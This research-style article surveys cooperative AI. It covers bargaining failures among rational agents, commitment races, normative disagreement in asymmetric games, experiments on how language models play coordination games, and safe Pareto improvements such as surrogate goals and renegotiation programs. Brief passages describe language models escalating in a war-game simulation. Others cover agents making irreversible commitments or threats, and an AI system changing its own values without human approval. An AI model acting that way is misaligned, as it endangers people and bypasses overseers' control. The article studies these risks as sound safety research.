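Now suppose that both states know all these figures and would keep any agreement. They still have to choose one. Any odds that give the first state an average between 4 and 8 are better than war for both. If the first state insists on 7 and the second on 5, their demands total 12 when only 10 is available, and they end up fighting. Clifton argues that AI systems may likewise come into conflict, even if they are rational and all prefer peace, because they select different peaceful equilibria.

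### Careful commitments

Clifton's main example is a version of Chicken played with threats. Two agents want the same prize, and each can commit to carrying out a costly threat unless the other gives up the prize. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1, an agent who makes no threat gets nothing, and each gets −9 if both make threats and carry them out. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent makes the threat one time in ten and gets 0 on average.

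A more careful agent can instead commit to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. Clifton suggests that agents compare such a split with what they would expect from the mixed equilibrium. In this game, that expected payoff is 0, so any split that gives both agents something is an improvement. The agents can choose among the many possible splits by using a bargaining solution, a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of the agents' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

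If both agents use the same solution, each prefers the careful commitment to the original game, and nobody carries out a threat. But suppose the second agent has no use for more than half of the prize, so half is worth 1 to it and a third is worth 2/3. The Nash solution splits the prize equally, giving the agents utilities of 1/2 and 1, with a product of 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent two thirds of the prize and the second one third, so that each gets 2/3 of its maximum utility. If the first agent commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and the second to the Nash split, the first demands two thirds of the prize and the second demands half. These demands add up to more than the whole prize, so both agents carry out their threats.

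Clifton acknowledges that the scheme is brittle. It also fails if the agents use the same solution but estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Committing to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, would be more robust, but the agents would have to agree on the procedure. For cases where bargaining fails, the agenda discusses surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the target does not really value.

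### Understanding, talk, commitment and institutions

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes four things that help agents reach a good outcome: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Sometimes understanding is enough. For example, a researcher who is happy to work on either of two problems, as long as she has a collaborator, only needs to know which one her colleague prefers. In the stag hunt, hunters who understand the payoffs perfectly may still need to communicate.

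In Chicken, one driver may announce that she will drive straight on, but the other gains by pretending not to hear or believe her. Commitment can succeed where talk fails, because a driver who sees that the other car can no longer turn will swerve. But both drivers can commit, and Clifton warns of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself first and both may do so at once. Making AI systems more transparent to one another could help them notice dangerous commitments in time, but it also makes commitments more tempting, since a driver has little reason to throw out her steering wheel if nobody can see her do it.

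Institutions such as conventions, norms and laws can point all players to the same equilibrium, or change the payoffs to make the choice easier. This requires someone to build an institution that all sides accept. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of cooperation.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between miscoordination, in which agents with the same objectives fail to achieve them, and conflict, in which agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. This broad definition of conflict includes overfishing a shared lake, which may happen simply because each fisher gains by taking more. Disagreement over equilibria is a narrower cause of conflict, and it can operate even when no one would gain by breaking an agreement.

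### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting this kind of conflict between AI systems has four premises:

1. Different developers will build AI systems that bargain with one another for different principals.
2. Many of these encounters will have several efficient equilibria, which the principals rank differently.
3. No rule for choosing among these equilibria is uniquely rational, so the systems may follow different rules.
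4. The systems will sometimes act, or commit themselves, before they have reached a binding agreement.

If all four conditions hold, AI systems can fail to make a deal even when each would prefer one and none is stupid, malicious or disobedient. Dafoe and colleagues call getting a machine to do what its principal wants a "vertical" coordination problem, and getting several principals to cooperate a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one.

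The least controversial premise is that different developers will build the systems, since competing companies already sell agents. This may matter less than it seems, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing, which could give the models similar ideas of fairness. But even two copies of a single model can clash if their principals tell them to insist on different terms.

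Efficient equilibria that the parties rank differently are also common. In almost any sale, a range of prices would benefit both buyer and seller. But symmetric cases have an easy solution, as Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, so the hard cases are the asymmetric ones. In the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, which is symmetric, the players can toss a coin that both can see and use the result to choose where to go. This maximises their total payoff and treats them equally, so every impartial rule selects it.

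The formal theories disagree, as the premise about rationality requires. But agents do not need a uniquely rational rule if they share an arbitrary one, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Developers could publish a common standard for bargaining. Each would prefer a standard that favours its own customers, but a developer whose systems will sometimes act for buyers and sometimes for sellers has less at stake in the choice. The argument is therefore weaker for routine commerce than for a dispute between two governments that already know which side they are on.

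One objection to the premise about timing is that more capable systems will talk until they agree. Hammond and colleagues are hopeful about miscoordination, but they think that greater capability could make conflict worse. They compare AI systems that overcome human cooperation problems to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. Their doubt is reasonable because negotiation is itself a game with several equilibria, in which one side gains by holding out if the other gives in. Talk works best when delay does little harm and nobody has made a commitment yet, so the argument has little force without deadlines, harmful delay or early commitments.

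Two AI systems with different habits about what counts as a fair offer can deadlock even if neither represents the situation as a game. The argument therefore requires only incompatible behaviour, and it holds even if agents do not "select equilibria". Some researchers doubt that they do, and Hammond and colleagues note that the description is contentious. A language model that refuses an offer, for example, has probably not computed any equilibria.

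### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues study this possibility in an asymmetric version of Battle of the Sexes. If both players go to the Bach concert, they get payoffs of 4 and 1. If both go to Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts, they get nothing. A welfare function scores outcomes by combining the players' payoffs, and three familiar ones each give a different answer about which concert is better.

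| Outcome | Average payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A fair coin decides for both | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Maximising the sum of the players' payoffs selects Bach, maximising the smaller payoff selects Stravinsky, and maximising the product, which is the Nash solution, selects the coin flip. If one player maximises the sum and the other maximises the minimum, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this situation normative disagreement. Each player follows a principle that treats both of them impartially, but both do worse than if they had agreed on either principle.

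Impartiality rules out some demands. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player might prefer the latter, but no impartial welfare function would, because it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. The remaining rules are harder to rank. The sum and the minimum depend on comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. If the numbers that represent the second player's payoffs were tripled, the concerts' payoffs would become (4, 3) and (2, 6), and each of these two rules would switch to the other concert. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions avoid this problem, but under the Nash solution a player can end up worse off when there is more to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an option that nobody would choose disappears.

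Stastny and colleagues then tested whether learning algorithms run into this problem. They used two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and two asymmetric bargaining games, including the concert game above. In one algorithm, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its actions affect what the other learns. The other algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat, learns with its partner to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes the partner if it stops cooperating.

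Agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution, even with partners from a separate training run. In the bargaining games, they did well with the partners they had trained with, slightly worse with separately trained partners that followed the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that followed a different one. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but different training runs still settled on different concerts, so agents can disagree without having a theory of fairness. In the more complex bargaining game, where players collect coins on a grid, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

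The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts several welfare functions. When its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from those it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. If two such agents accept the same two welfare functions but start with different ones, each new pick gives them an even chance of matching. In the experiments with the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no accepted welfare function in common.

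A flexible agent can be exploited, because it ends up following whatever rule a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, suppose each player can either be flexible or insist on its favourite concert. If we ignore the rounds lost before they match, two flexible players get average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. A stubborn first player gets 4 against a flexible partner, a stubborn second player gets 2, and two stubborn players get nothing. The players therefore face a game of Chicken over who will be flexible. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding deadlock and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. Their experiments also made the problem easier than it would often be in practice, because the agents knew each other's payoffs.

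### How language models play these games

Language models are more flexible than these agents and were trained on a great deal of writing about fairness and game theory, but early results were poor. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but badly in repeated Battle of the Sexes. It tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated between the two. It began to alternate as well once the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing.

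More recent models do better, at least with copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games without communication, each told that its partner was the same model. A score of 0 means the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means the best possible joint payoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included Battle of the Sexes. In the ordinary concert game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, a score of 0.5 means the players match 74% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium.

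Several smaller models did much worse than random play in games that required the copies to behave differently. Gemma 4 e4B, for example, scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes. The two copies in this game prefer different concerts, so if both reason the same way, "I will go to the concert I prefer", one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky.

Models from different developers differ more in how often they cooperate than in how often they coordinate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Average coordination rates were fairly similar, between 62% and 85%, but they combine results from Battle of the Sexes with those from the stag hunt, a focal-point game and matching pennies, in which one player wants to avoid a match. Cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma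 ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed between versions, rising from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A principal who has learned how another company's agent behaves may have to learn it again after an update.

One of Affonso's results counts against the argument for conflict. In a game where two players each demand a share of a sum and get nothing if their combined demands exceed it, models playing against other models demanded between 32% and 51% on average, so two typical demands would fit within the total or exceed it only slightly. However, an equal split is an obvious focal point in that game, and an asymmetric dispute may not have one.

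Models and people do not always find the same things salient. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from a human experiment in which players had to choose the same answer. The main group of models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, did about as well as people on the questions used in Amsterdam but clearly worse on those used in Nottingham, whose answers depended more on culture. Asking the models to choose the most culturally relevant answer closed the gap. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B's longer chains of reasoning often ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a list whose order the researchers had shuffled.

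Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two players divide discs on a board, and both lose points for any disc they disagree about. They paired the models with recorded human choices. The larger and smaller GPT-oss models both earned about 28.5 points, but the larger model's human partners earned 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes, while longer reasoning again made no clear difference. This gives some support to the hope that more capable systems will clash less. The board may have helped, because giving each player the nearest discs is a natural way to divide them.

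Evidence is mixed on whether communication helps AI agents coordinate. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, let pairs of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick agents exchange a message before each round, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, messages helped Llama 4 sustain cooperation but made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative overall. Messages helped less in Battle of the Sexes. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never choosing the same option to doing so moderately often, but with messages they improved only a little. The effects varied by language and the Battle of the Sexes results were unstable, so the study is stronger evidence that messages don't reliably help than that they do harm.

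### From small games to serious disputes

These games isolate the problem by leaving out most of a real negotiation. The players know all the payoffs, have a fixed list of options and play for points. Real negotiators can add side payments, bring in a mediator, wait, or protect a reputation, all of which can make agreement easier. But they may also hide how much they want a deal, or have already made threats they cannot withdraw. A 74% match rate in the concert game therefore gives no estimate of how often AI systems would fail to settle a territorial dispute.

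More realistic simulations make it harder to isolate the cause of a conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 war game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start, but arms races can have many causes besides disagreement over equilibria. A closer test would pair leading models from different developers in an asymmetric dispute, give their principals different ideas of fairness, and let the models make binding threats. None of these studies ran such a test. Affonso paired models from different developers, but only the 16 mostly cheaper ones, and tested the nine leading models against fixed strategies.

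## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the damage without agreeing on an equilibrium

Principals who cannot make their AI systems agree on an equilibrium could still make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original game.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to claim the desert, or use it only to defend its own borders and let the other country have the desert. If both armies claim the desert, a devastating war follows. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgement it trusts but whose choice it cannot predict.

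A country could also raise no army and either send its leader to claim the desert or stay out. If two unarmed leaders both claim it, nobody gets hurt. The commissions would normally ignore these options, because a country with an army could invade one without. But both parliaments can instruct their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war, for instance by cutting the commissioners' pay as much as a war would have. The commissions then face the same dilemma as before, but if they would have started a war, they now send two leaders to argue in the desert. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

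Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions does not change how they play.
- They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if, apart from the names of the actions, each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of that player's payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

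Neither assumption involves probabilities, which matters because the parties may have no idea how their representatives will play, or may disagree about it. Two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss over who has to swerve. An SPI avoids this difficulty because it improves on the original game outcome by outcome. A clash is as likely as before, but it does less harm.

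### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, Concede.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving always earns him more. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. If the players can pay each other, they can share the difference.

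They do this with a token game. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time. The words mean nothing by themselves, but the players have committed in advance to act on them as follows.

| Words on the papers | What the players then do | Payoffs | Original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |
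| First "dare", second "swerve" | Second concedes, first pays him 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | Second concedes, first pays him 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Second concedes, first pays him 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as the original game without Concede. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the other player dares with probability below 1/6. If the players would have followed the mixed equilibrium, each now gets about 3.83 on average instead of 2.67. If they would both have dared, each now loses 2 instead of 9.

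The players still crash on purpose 5 times in 12 because the improvement is safe only if the clash stays as bad relative to the other outcomes as it was in the original game. Suppose they made mutual daring harmless instead, with a payoff of 4 each. Daring would then be better whatever the other player did, so both would dare, and a player who would have earned 5 in the original game would get only 4.

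### When such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out which games allow an SPI when players can make payments. One always exists if none of the outcomes that the representatives might reach has the highest total payoff available. If some do, an SPI requires that one player get the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes. That payoff must be either the best or the worst this player could get, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff. Ordinary Chicken with payoffs of (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) fails this test because all three outcomes have the highest total and each player's payoff varies among them. The symmetric concert game fails for the same reason.

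The asymmetric concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, passes this test. The players can leave the Bach payoffs unchanged, raise the Stravinsky payoffs to (3, 2), and raise the payoffs for failing to meet from (0, 0) to (2, 0). This is an SPI because an SPI only has to leave nobody worse off, but all the gains go to the first player, so the second may see little reason to agree to it.

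Players can sometimes create an SPI by destroying some of their own payoff, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call money burning. In one of their games, an SPI has to raise an outcome of (4, 0) to (5, 0), because any change to the second player's payoffs would make him worse off in another outcome. The players can get to (5, 0) by reaching an outcome worth 5 to each, after which the second player destroys his 5. In two-player games, burning can benefit both players only if an SPI was already available without it.

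A third method uses an outside bettor and works in nearly every game whose total payoff varies. The players first sell the bettor a certificate and commit to choosing an outcome with the highest total, whatever they write on their papers. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the original game assigns to what they wrote, and the certificate holder gets whatever is left. In ordinary Chicken, the highest total is 6 and each player loses 9 if both dare, so the certificate pays 6 + 18 = 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. A bettor who expects each player to write "dare" with probability 1/6 will pay up to 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, which the players split. Only the bettor needs probabilities. The players must not learn the price until they have played, because it could change what they expect of each other, and the bettor must have no influence on the game.

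Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often the methods without a bettor help by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with burning or payments produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods and yielded larger gains, with payments doing best. This is a fair comparison of the methods, but random payoffs are a poor guide to how often a real dispute would allow an SPI.

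The assumption that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way can fail. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both satisfy it, but people often coordinate using the names of actions, and a commissioner who would never risk a war might risk a quarrel between leaders even at the same cost to her pay. Representatives who compare payoffs between players can also violate it. In the asymmetric concert game, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs chooses Bach. After the improvement described above, the payoffs for each concert sum to 5, so the agent is indifferent. Principals can reduce this problem by keeping familiar names for the actions and rescaling both players' payoffs by the same amount, where the game allows it.

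### Surrogate goals

One form of safe Pareto improvement (SPI) for AI systems is the surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed as a way to redirect threats towards something worthless. Clifton took up the idea in his research agenda.

Suppose a blackmailer could threaten to burn down a company's warehouse, and the effort and risk of doing so would lower his payoff by 2. The company's AI negotiator treats burning a worthless heap of straw as equally bad, but burning the straw would lower the blackmailer's payoff by only 1. The negotiator is equally likely to pay in either case, so the blackmailer does better to threaten the straw. He demands the same amount and gets it just as often, but when the negotiator refuses, the company loses only straw.

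The blackmailer may doubt that the negotiator cares about straw. To compensate the threatener for this risk, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), which sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation, suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the real target. The agent does not need to change its values in general, as long as it responds to threats in this way. The threatener does not have to sign anything, since it only has to find the new threat more attractive than the old one.

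### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

Another form of safe Pareto improvement leaves the agents' goals unchanged and changes what happens after bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies principals who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. In its example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. One slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives 1 and 3, a third gives 1 each, and they get nothing if they don't meet. If each principal is confident enough that the other will give in, each program insists on its principal's favourite slot and there is no meeting.

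A renegotiation program starts from the same demand but has a fallback:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, it follows its original plan.
2. If the other program does, it works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, each program proposes an improvement. They carry it out if the proposals match, and otherwise keep to their original plans.

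If both assistants propose the third slot, the principals meet and get 1 each instead of nothing.

Simulated conflict applies this idea to war. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the territorial dispute described earlier, if the two states make incompatible demands, they draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war. The draw is worth 6 and 4 to them, compared with 4 and 2 for fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as an imperfect historical precedent.

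"Safe" only means no worse than the original outcome. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents make incompatible demands about the values of a future AI system, and one has threatened to set off a doomsday device if it does not get its way. Under their renegotiation programs, both agents instead try to seize power without the device, which is much better than the original outcome but still not good.

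### Choosing among improvements

Agents may agree that they want an SPI but disagree about which one. In Chicken with Concede, the first player could propose adding 2 to her payoff in every outcome and leaving the second player's unchanged, and he could propose the reverse. Both proposals are safe and feasible. If each player insists on their own, they end up playing the original game and face the kind of bargaining problem that the SPI was meant to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make this selection problem harder, because payments let players shift the gains from one to the other.

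DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each player's program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept in place of conflict, and this set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players don't need to agree on which rule is best, because a player who prefers another rule can adjust her set to get the result she would get under that rule. Under certain conditions, each player expects to do at least as well if she adds a particular fallback to her set. If everyone does this, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome she likes least.

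In the version of Chicken where each driver gets −10 from a crash and −1 from yielding alone, the guarantee means that neither driver can get less than −1. The fallback gives a stubborn driver no more than she would have had by yielding, so she has no reason to hold out for it. The guarantee does not help in the territorial example, because each state expects more from war than from giving up all the territory, so war already meets it. The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse for everyone than surrender, as a nuclear war might be.

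### When each agent prefers to take part

An SPI is better for everyone once everyone has adopted it, but this does not show that each party will choose to adopt it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld has pointed out a related gap in the original argument. The parliaments' new instructions are better than telling the commissions to play the original game as well as they can, but the argument does not rule out that a parliament could instead order its army into the desert and hope that the other side gives way.

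DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by starting from whatever program a player was going to use and showing that she does at least as well by adding renegotiation to it. If the other program ignores the addition, nothing changes, and if it also renegotiates, she may avoid a conflict. The proof of the guarantee needs several conditions:

- The players know each other's payoffs, and their programs can read each other exactly.
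- They choose their programs independently.
- Each is certain that others will not respond to her fallback by bargaining harder.
- When two programs look equally good to her, she picks the one that accepts more outcomes.

The condition about bargaining harder is the most questionable. The published program offers its fallback to any partner that uses the same kind of program, so a partner has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. DiGiovanni acknowledges this and proposes to offer the fallback only to partners that do not bargain harder in response, but this fix still needs a formal check. An agent might also follow a cruder rule, such as bargaining harder against any partner that uses SPIs.

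### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

The same worry arises before anyone writes a program. Just as insurance can make drivers less careful, a less harmful substitute for war can make negotiators less willing to compromise. In the territorial dispute, the first state would gain by accepting an offer of 5 if the alternative were a war worth 4. Once it can count on a lottery worth 6, it has no reason to accept 5. The second state might then refuse to take part in the lottery.

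DiGiovanni proposes participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part in the safe Pareto improvement, so the counterpart loses no bargaining power by joining. In the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, renegotiation programs meet this condition by design because each program keeps its original demand and the players choose independently.

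A stricter condition, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, may be necessary. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but only because it expected the counterpart to take part when it chose that figure. If it had known the counterpart would not, it would have demanded 50%, and foreknowledge independence would require it to demand that amount. Researchers have not settled which condition a counterpart would insist on.

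Under the stricter condition, it would matter whether an AI system adopts its surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. If the system adopts the goal first and then sets its demands, it has something to lose from provoking threats. If its principal sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will target something the principal doesn't value, the principal can be reckless.

### Commitments that are missing or come too early

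All these schemes depend on promises that the other side can check, because a state that loses a simulated war will be tempted to fight a real one, and a player who has to pay after a token game will be tempted to keep the money. DiGiovanni and colleagues point to smart contracts, which carry out transactions automatically, and to climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones. For AI systems, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that it may become possible to fine-tune a model to have a surrogate goal, and to verify commitments with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify than a renegotiation program, because the counterpart would only need to check that the goal has changed, not how the agent would have behaved in situations that never arose.

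The commitment races that Clifton warns of can also rule out an SPI. If two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same, they can no longer adopt an SPI. They could have promised to back down if their demands clashed, but each may have feared that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, a rule forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval, so the system could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. Developers have good reason to be wary of this exception, because the system would have to judge for itself when it applied.

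DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because they might improve in other areas without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported an informal impression that models at the time were "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with a lot of background material, although they helped with some tasks. Newer models may do better. The Center plans to test whether models make irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or misjudge other parties' incentives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) has since described how to run such tests.
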